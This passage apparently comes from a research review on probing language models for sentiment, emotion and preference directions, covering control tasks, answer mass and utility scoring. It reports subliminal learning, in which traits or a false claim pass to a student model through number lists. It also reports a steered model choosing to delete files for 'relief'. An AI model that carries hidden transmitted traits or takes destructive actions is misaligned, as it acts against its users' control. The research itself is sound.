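In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. They wrote positive and negative accounts of the same event in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In one pair written for children, a restaurant changes the time for its tables and either tells everyone or "didn't tell everyone well". The full set covered 221 events in eight styles with two outcomes each, for a total of 3,536 texts.

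For each pair, they subtracted the model's activation on the negative text from its activation on the positive one, which removes most of what the two texts share, including their topic. They then added up the differences from 155 events and scaled the sum to length 1 to get a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for each family of styles on new events aligned closely with this direction (median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98).

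The individual differences lined up much less closely with the shared direction, which accounted for only 17% to 30% of their squared length. If a difference has length 10 and 18% of its squared length lies along the shared direction, the remaining part has length √82, or about 9.1. Averages line up better because whatever is peculiar to one event tends to cancel out.

After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell the tones and audiences apart better than they could with shuffled style labels, so some of what remained depended on style. They summarised this structure in two small subspaces, one for tone and one for audience. Each has three dimensions, because four averages measured from their common centre can span at most three. Two dimensions captured at least 90% of the variation between the averages.

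They then erased each subspace from new examples. Measures of how well the styles could be distinguished fell to 46–64% of their original level, while erasing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. They edited only recorded activations, so the result shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

To test whether Llama uses these tone directions, the researchers prompted it for a sentence in one tone and steered it by adding the direction for a different tone as it wrote. A GPT-4o judge compared each result with four controls, including a random direction and a wrong tone, and preferred the steered sentence in 564 of 608 comparisons. The outcome stayed positive or negative as the prompt required in 150 of 152 sentences. The formal–casual direction also correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs of human-written sentences.

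This matters for measuring attitude because a probe trained on enthusiastic praise and restrained criticism could learn differences in strength of expression as well as sentiment. The study's positive texts are also about events that turned out well, so the shared direction may represent good outcomes rather than anyone's attitude to them.

### Emotion directions

The largest study of emotions inside a language model is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They extracted a direction for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model first wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion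 should be clear. For an emotion *e*, the vector is

*v*(*e*) = average over stories about *e* − average over the stories for all the emotions

Because every emotion appears with every topic, this subtraction largely cancels out the topics. The researchers also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since those directions are unlikely to be about emotion. They removed enough of them to account for half the variance in those dialogues.

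The main axis of variation among the 171 vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second axis correlated with arousal at 0.66. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 using the same procedure on Gemma-2-27b, which was not trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. A valence axis is therefore not unique to Claude or to models trained as assistants.

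An emotion vector could still respond to vocabulary instead of the emotion itself. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes and the wording stays almost the same. For example, a vector that tracks fear should respond more to a message saying a child has been missing for ten hours than to one saying ten minutes. This test gives better evidence that the vectors track what matters at that point in the text than sorting stories by emotion does.

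The vectors are less reliable for pinpointing an emotion within a passage. Hollowell ran his vectors on 47,274 documents and found that the strongest responses were generally in emotional passages. But for 53% of the emotions, the strongest response was at a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, compared with 66% for random directions. Of the top documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but the strongest response fell on that word in only nine. This may be partly because sentiment gathers at commas and names, as Tigges and colleagues described, and partly because many of the documents replace people's names with numbered placeholders.

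The vectors were also related to Claude's preferences between activities. Steering with them changed those preferences, so they can influence choice, which a good score on a sorting test can't establish. This could happen in at least two ways. The added vector might make an activity seem better to the model, or it might make the model play a happier or angrier character who would choose differently.

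Other work also links these vectors to what a model learns to pursue. According to Hollowell, Han and colleagues (2026) derived an axis from the rewards in a reinforcement-learning task, and it closely matched the valence axis of emotion vectors built from stories (*R*² = 0.948). The axis was already partly present in models trained only to predict text. Probes fitted to a model's choices test the connection between valence and preference more directly.

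### How much the words alone explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well emotions can be identified without a language model. He represented each story as the average of its words' fixed vectors, ignoring word order, and then built emotion directions as Sofroniew and colleagues did. He used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model that was likewise instructed not to name the emotion.

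He measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen story about an emotion scores higher on that emotion's direction than a randomly chosen story about a different emotion. Guessing gives 0.5. On new topics, the averaged word vectors scored 0.84 to 0.88. Directions built only from the emotions' names scored 0.75 to 0.80.

The ban on naming the emotion therefore does little to rule out a simple explanation. A story about a desperate man may leave out "desperate" but say that he was arrested, lost his job and was left by his wife, and words for such events tend to appear near "desperate" in other texts. Barenholtz also tested comments written by people, and removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

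These results show that a high score on a sorting test is weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. They don't rule out that language models have something better than word associations. Averaged word vectors can't reverse the valence of "fail" after "never" or explain the effects of steering. In Maria's sentence, averaging would also mix "hates" with "praises" and lose the information about who does which.

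A probe can also do well on information that hardly affects the model's answers. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, took eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. A probe using only a tweet's readings on these directions classified the tweet as positive or negative with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. The researchers then removed the directions from the activations and had the model classify tweets itself.

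Removing a direction with larger readings changes the activations more, so a bigger loss of accuracy might only reflect a bigger disturbance. Khan and colleagues therefore adjusted how much of the emotion directions they removed so that the activations changed as much as when they removed random directions. Removing the emotion directions then reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing the random ones. On film reviews, the extra loss was below one point and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

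This looks very different from the 76% loss that Tigges and colleagues reported, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. Tigges and colleagues selected a direction for its effect on sentiment answers and removed it in every layer. Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions in a single layer, so the model could still use any sentiment information stored in other directions.

### Whose attitude does each probe read?

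Most studies of sentiment and emotion use texts that contain only one attitude. A researcher could isolate Maria's attitude by changing the two verbs independently. For each of the four resulting sentences, the table shows the correct answer and the average valence of the two verbs.

| Sentence | Maria's attitude | Public's attitude | Average verb valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria loves the opera that everyone praises | +1 | +1 | +1 |
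| Maria loves the opera that everyone mocks | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Maria hates the opera that everyone praises | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Maria hates the opera that everyone mocks | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The output of a probe for Maria's attitude should change with the first verb but not with the second. A probe that only averages the verbs would have a correlation of 0.71 with her attitude, so a high correlation isn't enough to show that a probe reads her attitude. To separate her attitude from the valence of the verb, researchers could compare "Maria can't get enough of the opera" with "Maria has had enough of the opera", which share most of their words but express opposite attitudes.

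Emotion vectors have the same problem. They come from stories in which a character feels the emotion, but a vector for "angry" doesn't by itself identify who is angry. Sofroniew and colleagues also built a probe for a character's lasting emotional state, but it failed, responding weakly to ordinary documents and picking out passages with little emotional content. A vector's direction can also depend on how researchers elicit the emotion. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person descriptions when it compares models, because earlier work had found that role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction.

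*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whose state a direction represents. In 25 open models, it used sentences about painful situations to build a direction, then took readings along it just before the model replied in 420 conversations. Measured in standard deviations from the average conversation, the readings averaged +0.43 when the user insulted or mistreated the model, −0.60 when the user described their own suffering, and −0.35 in neutral conversations. Directions for fear and negative emotion gave higher readings for the user's suffering than for mistreatment of the model.

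Wording alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers changed "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that users insulted themselves, the reading fell from +0.58 to +0.12. Pain directions built from fixed word vectors didn't reproduce the large gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering.

But "the model" could mean the network, the assistant persona, or whoever speaks next in the conversation. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply. The gap between harm and suffering hardly changed, from 1.07 to 0.98. It also remained when the character about to reply was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When they presented each conversation as lines in a novel, the gap fell to 0.55. These results are consistent with a direction that tracks whoever is about to reply, but the researchers consider the question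 open because they couldn't tell whether the models had really taken on the characters.

A simpler case is the valence of single words. In *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether people rate a word as positive or negative. The classifier was more accurate in deeper layers and worked better for Chinese prompts than for Dutch ones. The table lists it with the other probes.

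| Probe | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier (Yuan and colleagues) | Valence of single words | Anyone's attitude in a sentence |
| Sentiment direction (Tigges and colleagues) | Word valence, adjusted for negation in later layers, and the sentiment of film reviews | Which of two people holds an attitude |
| Shared sentiment direction (Du and colleagues) | Whether a text describes a good or bad outcome | The attitude of the speaker or of anyone in the text |
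| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | The emotion relevant at a point in the text, with some influence on preferences | Who feels the emotion, and whether the model evaluates the option itself |
| Pain direction (Tagliabue and colleagues) | Harm directed at whoever is about to reply | Whether it belongs to the network, the persona or the position in the conversation |

None of these probes has yet isolated the model's own evaluation of the opera. The emotion vectors come closest because they affect preferences, but they could do so by changing the character the model is playing.

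### Random labels

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself from its training examples, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as

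selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

They tried this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an earlier language model called ELMo. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer had 97.3% accuracy on the real labels but 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have looked equally good if judged only by their accuracy on the real labels. Yuan and colleagues used a multilayer classifier for word valence, so random labels would be a useful check on their result.

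Which layer looks best can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4). The first layer may have seemed better only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in the method. Accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the underlying model had random weights, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. A low selectivity score may therefore reflect how clearly the model represents individual words, as well as how much the probe can memorise.

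Random labels are less informative for whole sentences than for words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a version in which each input gets a random label. New sentences get new random labels, so even a probe that memorized all its training labels would do no better than chance on them. Hewitt and Liang labelled words because words recur in new sentences. It also helps to test a probe on words outside its training set, as Tigges and colleagues did by fitting their direction to adjectives and testing it on verbs.

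Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels can't show whether it has learned frequency, topic or emotional strength, because shuffling the labels also removes those differences between the classes. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, therefore also compares the probe with the best classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of texts. For emotion, Barenholtz's averaged word vectors can serve as this baseline.

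### Matching topic, frequency and strength

Pairs like those of Du and colleagues are a good way to keep a probe from learning topic instead of sentiment. If a probe's positive examples are about holidays and its negative ones about hospitals, it may learn to tell holidays from hospitals. A positive and a negative account of the same event share a topic, so the probe can't use topic to tell them apart. All accounts of an event should also go in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe can't score better by recognising the event.

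Word frequency should be controlled, as in an association test. The adjectives in the two sets should be about equally common, and the finished probe should not score common neutral words higher than rare ones.

Emotional strength is the easiest difference to overlook. Tigges and colleagues found one direction for sentiment and another for emotionally charged words, whether good or bad. If *x* is the direction for strength and *y* the direction for sentiment, positive words lie along *p* = *x* + *y* and negative words along *n* = *x* − *y*. Only if the positive and negative words are equally strong does strength cancel out, leaving *p* − *n* = 2*y*.

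Suppose each word has two coordinates, strength and sentiment, and the probe's direction is the difference between the positive and negative examples. If the positive examples are like "superb", at (1, 1), and the negative ones are mild words like "mediocre", at (0.2, −0.2), the difference is (0.8, 1.2). Along this direction, "astonishing", at (1, 0), scores 0.8, while "nice", at (0.2, 0.2), scores only 0.4, so a strong neutral word appears to be better liked than a mildly pleasant one. If the researcher replaces "mediocre" with "dreadful", at (1, −1), the difference becomes (0, 2) and "astonishing" scores zero.

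Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether their pain direction was responding to any intense experience by also testing it on sentences about intensely positive ones. In all 25 models, it separated these from the sentences about pain. The averaged word vectors in Barenholtz's study did this much less well, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, so the language models have a clear advantage over word associations on this test.

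It is safer to match the examples before subtracting an arousal direction from the activations, because subtracting a badly estimated direction would leave some of the effect of strength in place. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* fits separate directions for valence and arousal, combining several axes of variation, and recovers its valence scores with a correlation of 0.97 and its arousal scores with a correlation of 0.87. But the arousal axis is less stable in other studies. In the two models that van der Ben and colleagues tested, its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the typical correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

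## How readily a model says something, and how probes can track that instead

A probe's examples can match on topic, word frequency and emotional strength but still differ in another kind of salience, how readily the model says each one. Suppose a probe learns from pairs of foods, one that people like and one that they don't. If the model also names the liked food more readily, the probe can tell the two apart by tracking that readiness instead of the liking, and its accuracy will look the same either way.

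### Counting what a model brings up

A simple way to measure readiness is to let a model write freely and count what it mentions. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo-3-7B write 90 tokens after each of two prompts, "[name] is best known for" and "Here are some facts about [name]. First,". They counted a fact as mentioned if a distinctive word from it appeared in either text. Across 14 kinds of fact, the share mentioned ranged from 96% for the country a city is in to 6% for a superhero's archenemy. People's fathers came up only 11% of the time, but this doesn't mean that the model has a negative attitude toward fathers.

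The researchers compared these counts with an internal readout, the entity lens. A lens translates activations from the middle of a model into words. The entity lens adapts the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to find what a model is poised to say. A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens averages these matrices over many texts and multiplies an activation by the result to rank the words the activation pushes the model towards. The entity lens instead averages over sentences of the form "[name] is known for", using names of one type of thing, such as countries.

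Facts that the model mentioned more often were also more likely to appear in the lens's top five words, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.57 across the 14 kinds. But a low reading can mean that the name evokes something else. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top words included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also a type of machine tool.

A model's readiness to say something about a particular subject also differs from word frequency. Across 28 kinds of fact, the lens's scores correlated at only 0.10 with the model's general tendency to produce the answer words, measured with ten generic openings.

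Another version of the lens subtracts the activations for reference people from those for the person being studied. For 61 French speakers, the word "French" typically ranked 47th when the eight reference people were not French, but 665th when they were, because the subtraction removed what the person shared with the references. Comparing a pleasant thing only with other pleasant things could remove its pleasantness from the result in the same way.

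### Answer mass

Probes for correctness, safety or bias usually read activations at the end of an answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such probes mostly track how probable the answer was.

Their central quantity is answer mass, the total probability of all continuations that amount to the same answer. Suppose a model is asked how many legs a spider has. It gives a probability of 0.20 each to "8", "eight" and "It has eight legs", 0.30 to "six", and 0.10 to some other answer. The likeliest single continuation is "six", but the answer eight has a mass of 0.60 and the answer six only 0.30. The log-mass contrast between two answers *a* and *b* is

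log [ *m*(*a*) / *m*(*b*) ]

where *m* is answer mass. Here it is log (0.60 / 0.30), or about 0.69. It would be zero if the two answers were equally probable and −0.69 if their masses were swapped.

Free text is hard to group by meaning, so most of the experiments used multiple-choice questions, where the probability of an option's letter gives the mass of the whole answer. Yu and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options to reduce the effect of any preference for a position. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion. All four were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety).

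To separate correctness from probability mass, they trained the same kind of probe separately on two sets of examples. Each example paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe learned to score the right one higher. The model gave much more mass to the right answer in the aligned set and to the wrong answer in the conflict set. A probe that tracks correctness should learn the same thing from both sets, while one that tracks mass should learn to favour probable answers when trained on the aligned set and improbable ones when trained on the conflict set.

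Both probes then chose answers to the same new questions. The baseline picked the answer whose words had the highest average log probability. In all twelve combinations of four models and three tasks, the aligned probe beat the baseline and the conflict probe fell below it.

A split of this kind can also expose other shortcuts. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) splits examples by word frequency. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, as "X talks to Y" follows from "X whispers to Y". When the conclusion is valid, its verb is usually more common than the verb in the premise. Llama-3-8B had an AUC of 0.74 on examples that fit this pattern and 0.62 on those that went against it. Further training on such inferences raised the first figure to 0.85 but barely changed the second.

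### Learning from wrong answers only

Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, teaching them to give a higher score to the answer with more probability mass. The table shows how often these probes still chose the right answer to new questions.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, wrong-only probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, wrong-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
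| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 70% | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 83% | 52% | 67% |

A competent model usually assigns more probability to right answers than to wrong ones, so a probe that tracks only probability will still identify many right answers. High accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks correctness.

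The size of the advantage is less informative because the baseline is weak. It scores each answer without showing the model the other options, whereas the masses used in training came from prompts that listed every option. Mass is also hard to separate from what the model represents as true. Wrong answers with a lot of mass are often plausible, so a direction that tracks how plausible an answer is to the model could produce the same results.

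The pattern was less clear in mathematics. The aligned probe still did better than the conflict probe in all four models, but in Gemma-3-4B both beat the baseline. In a further test, a small Qwen chat model made 128 step-by-step attempts at each problem, and each probe selected one. The aligned probe selected a correct attempt for 79% of the problems and the conflict probe for 71%.

Concentration, a related quantity, is the probability that two independent answers will agree. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, which for the spider question is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Before the model answered, probes on the last token of the prompt identified which of two new questions had the higher concentration 63% to 78% of the time. A model that always accepts an offer has the same concentration as one that always refuses it, so a probe for attitude on that token could pick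 up decisiveness instead. Some brain areas similarly respond equally to loved and hated foods.

### A vector that favours whatever is ahead

If a direction tracks answer mass, steering along it should favour whichever answer was already more probable. Yu and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over questions where the model already leaned towards the right answer. They added this vector, always with the same sign, while the model processed new questions about social bias and safety.

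The answer that had more probability beforehand gained more log probability, whether it was right or wrong. In the spider example, such a vector might raise the contrast from 0.69 to 1.0, changing the odds on eight from 2:1 to about 2.7:1. In a model that favoured six by the same amount, it would raise the odds on six to about 2.7:1.

So a vector built to promote correct answers can promote incorrect ones. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and the measure was a change in log probability, which doesn't show how many answers the vector would flip.

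### From correct answers to attitudes

None of these tasks involved asking a model what it likes. BBQ comes closest because its questions are about social groups, but Yu and colleagues used the versions in which the text determines the answer, so the probe's labels were still about correctness. It is also uncertain whether the results hold for larger models, for chatbots or for open-ended answers about preferences.

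Attitude probes are most at risk of tracking how readily a model says something when they read activations at the end of an answer, such as "My favourite season is spring". The risk is probably smaller for a sentiment probe that reads activations at an adjective in a film review, where the model isn't choosing between answers.

When the labels come from outside the model, researchers can repeat the test by training one probe on pairs in which the model is more likely to name the food people prefer, and another on pairs in which it is more likely to name the food they dislike. If both probes track attitude, they should agree on new foods.

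This doesn't work when the labels are the model's own choices. If a question asks which of two things the model would choose, an answer's probability mass is the model's tendency to choose it, so the labels and the masses can't conflict. Researchers instead have to find out why one option has more mass, for example by asking the model which one to reject.

### Subtracting a baseline

Researchers had tried to remove readiness from models' answers years earlier. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of an answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. They proposed scoring each option by how much the question raises its probability above what it would be in that kind of task anyway:

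score(*a*) = log *P*(*a* | question) − log *P*(*a* | baseline prompt)

Suppose a model says "dog" with probability 0.30 and "owl" with probability 0.10 when asked for its favourite animal. When asked simply to name an animal, it says "dog" with a baseline probability of 0.40 and "owl" with 0.02. Dividing each animal's first probability by its baseline and taking the natural log gives scores of −0.29 for "dog" and 1.61 for "owl". The correction ranks "owl" first, even though "dog" is the more likely answer to both questions. But the result is fragile when baseline probabilities are small. If "owl" had a baseline of 0.10, its score would be zero.

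*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which divides a model's answer probabilities by the ones it gives for an input with no content, such as "N/A". With no worked examples in the prompt, this raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 44% to 74%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change which option wins if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the listed options for the spider question were "8" and "six", the gap would be 0.10 and the probability outside them 0.50, so competition could change the winner, and in this case it does.

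Later tests of these corrections give mixed results. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested contextual calibration on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose by 7 to 12 percentage points on yes–no questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell by 10 to 14 points on four-option exam questions. In the version trained to follow instructions, accuracy changed less, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4.

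The paper's own method corrects each option's log probability by subtracting that option's average over a small set of questions in which each option is correct equally often. It usually did better than contextual calibration, but the corrections seldom carried over to new conditions. A correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases when applied to another model of the same family, about 10% when the prompt format changed, and about 22% when the dataset changed.

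The choice of baseline also matters. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) compares six baselines for text generation and finds that none is best in every case. Using the prompt "Answer:" as the baseline, instead of a bare start-of-text marker, helped with mathematics problems but made ordinary prose worse.

A baseline seems easiest to defend when it removes exactly one thing. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) describes a correction for questions about pictures that uses the same question without the picture as its baseline. The correction fixed 148 answers about pictures that went against common sense. In 143 of them, the model had favoured the same wrong answer with and without the picture. The nearest equivalent for attitudes would be to compare "Name your favourite animal" with "Name an animal", which removes only the request for a favourite.

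Attitudes raise a further problem because they have no answer key. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that for two-way questions these corrections all move the point at which the answer switches from one label to the other, and differ only in where they put it. On an exam, a badly placed point shows up as lower accuracy. For "Do you like this?", the switching point is the neutral point, and there is no standard outside the model for where it belongs. Subtracting the average over a hundred such questions would make a model that likes almost everything look as though it liked only about half.

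*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the corrections also need a fixed list of answers. Researchers therefore can't apply them directly to an open conversation about what a model likes.

### "What is your favourite animal?"

Asking a model for its favourite animal became a standard measure of preference in research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. They gave a language model (the teacher) a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model (the student) on those numbers. After training, the student output "owl" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

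*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) follows Cloud and colleagues in scoring the pick rate, the share of replies with the animal's name among the first five tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) uses 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and counts the replies that contain the name. These measures are sensitive. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B named the target animal about 4% of the time with no system prompt and 98% of the time when told in a system prompt that it loved the animal.

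Most of these studies compare the student with one trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. This controls for any answer the model already gave readily, such as "dog". But the remaining rise in "owl" could come from the student saying the word more readily rather than liking owls more.

One explanation of subliminal learning relies only on how readily a model says a word. A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its final vector, so the output directions of unrelated tokens overlap. Zur and colleagues argued in 2025 that "owl" is entangled with particular numbers, such as "087". A teacher that is readier to say "owl" writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" becomes readier to say "owl". On this account, the student never needs to represent owls as good.

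Schrodi and colleagues later found that this overlap isn't necessary for the effect. They traced most of the learning to a small share of tokens at which teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. Their finding counts against entanglement as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that the student likes owls.

Other experiments raised the measure without any instruction to like an animal. Hadley and Gultepe made a steering vector for cats by taking the model's activations on "Tell me about cats", a prompt that doesn't mention liking them, and subtracting its average activations for 55 animals. Students trained on numbers from a teacher steered this way named the cat as their favourite more often. Morgulis and Hewitt fitted a vector directly to make the teacher give the target answer. Their students had higher pick rates than students of teachers with a system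 prompt, and the system prompt clearly passed on an animal in only one of four models. The same method also made students more likely to say that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, which is a false factual claim rather than a preference.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether students become more likely to produce the animal's name after any prompt. They measured the name's probability in small Pythia models after prompts such as "My favorite animal is the" and after unrelated ones such as "Two plus two is". The target animal's probability rose by 0.29 to 0.47 on the favourite-animal prompts but by only 0.018 on the unrelated ones. The combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly on the favourite-animal prompts, so the students hadn't become more likely to name animals in general.

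A different form of training had a much wider effect. The students continued ordinary web text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each next token. The researchers excluded from training any continuation that mentioned an animal. They excluded about 25% of these students' continuations, mostly for naming the target animal or something associated with it, but only about 4% of the control students' continuations. The animal had become much more salient by the free-writing measure.

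The test by Tang and colleagues separates a favourite from a word the model produces everywhere, but all its animal prompts are requests for a favourite or something close to it. The table adds two kinds of prompt that would help separate mention from liking, and shows what each explanation predicts for the probability of "owl".

| Explanation | "Two plus two is" | "The next animal on the list is the" | "My favourite animal is the" | "The animal I like least is the" |
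|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student says "owl" everywhere | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| The student says "owl" whenever an animal fits | little change | rises | rises | rises |
| The student has learned "owl" as the answer to one question | little change | little change | rises | little change |
| The student represents owls as good | little change | little change | rises | falls |

The results on the favourite-animal and unrelated prompts count against only the first explanation. The last column matters most, as the "worst" prompts did for reward models. If the original model is very unlikely to answer "owl" to the last prompt, that probability has little room to fall, so researchers should choose an animal that the model sometimes names there.

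Having a model choose from a fixed set of animals reduces the effect of how readily it says a particular word. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with two extra animals, a phoenix and a penguin, as distractors. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has models choose among pictures of six animals, with each animal appearing equally often in each position, so that chance is one in six. It also checks whether the model can find the animal when given its name, since a student that had only become better at recognising pandas might pick them more often. A model could still pick a picture because it stands out.

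## Probes trained on a model's own choices

A sentiment probe learns from labels that people chose, so it can detect what a text presents as good without showing what the model would pick. Researchers can instead have the model choose between options many times and train a probe to predict its choices. These choices are the model's revealed preferences, and the direction the probe learns is called a preference vector. This vector should come closer to the model's own evaluation than a sentiment direction does, provided the choices reflect preference rather than prominence.

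### Turning choices into scores

A single choice is poor evidence of a preference, because the model may have answered at random or picked whichever option came first. Researchers therefore offer many pairs of options many times and summarise the results as a single utility score for each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They then asked again with the order swapped and combined the answers.

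Their scoring method assumes that the utility of an option *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average *μ*(*x*), with variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If two options have the same average, the probability is Φ(0), or 0.5. If their averages differ by 1 and the bottom of the fraction is 1, it is Φ(1), or 0.84.

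Suppose a model chooses among three tasks: writing a story, checking a table and writing a scam email. It sees each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set every task's variance to ½, which makes the denominator 1.

| Pair | Observed choices | Gap between fitted scores | Predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story over table | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.50 | 69% |
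| Table over email | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.82 | 79% |
| Story over email | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1.32 | 91% |

No three scores reproduce these results exactly, because the story–table and table–email results imply gaps of 0.52 and 0.84, which add up to slightly more than the gap implied by the story–email result. Maximum likelihood finds the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which here are 0 for the email, 0.82 for the table and 1.32 for the story. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing.

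Balancing the order of the options prevents a bias toward one position from looking like a preference for a task. A model that always picked the first option would choose each task half the time, and all the scores would be equal. Order can have a very large effect. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model steered along a "pain" direction could choose relief that required deleting files. It did so in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described that option first, but in only 9.4% when it came second.

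### What a coherent ranking leaves open

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are less likely to have cyclical preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Linear probes also predicted the utility scores from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger.

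Coherent choices are not enough to distinguish preference from salience. A model that always picked the more familiar option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking of the options by familiarity, and a probe could learn to predict that ranking.

Even a genuine preference in a questionnaire may have little influence elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility scores for seven models, covering policies and whose lives to save, with lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. The scores predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks in a mock competition. In one version of the prompt, winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, one it had ranked low.

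Judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the text written for the favoured outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since the judges preferred the text written when the prompt urged the models to make an effort 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

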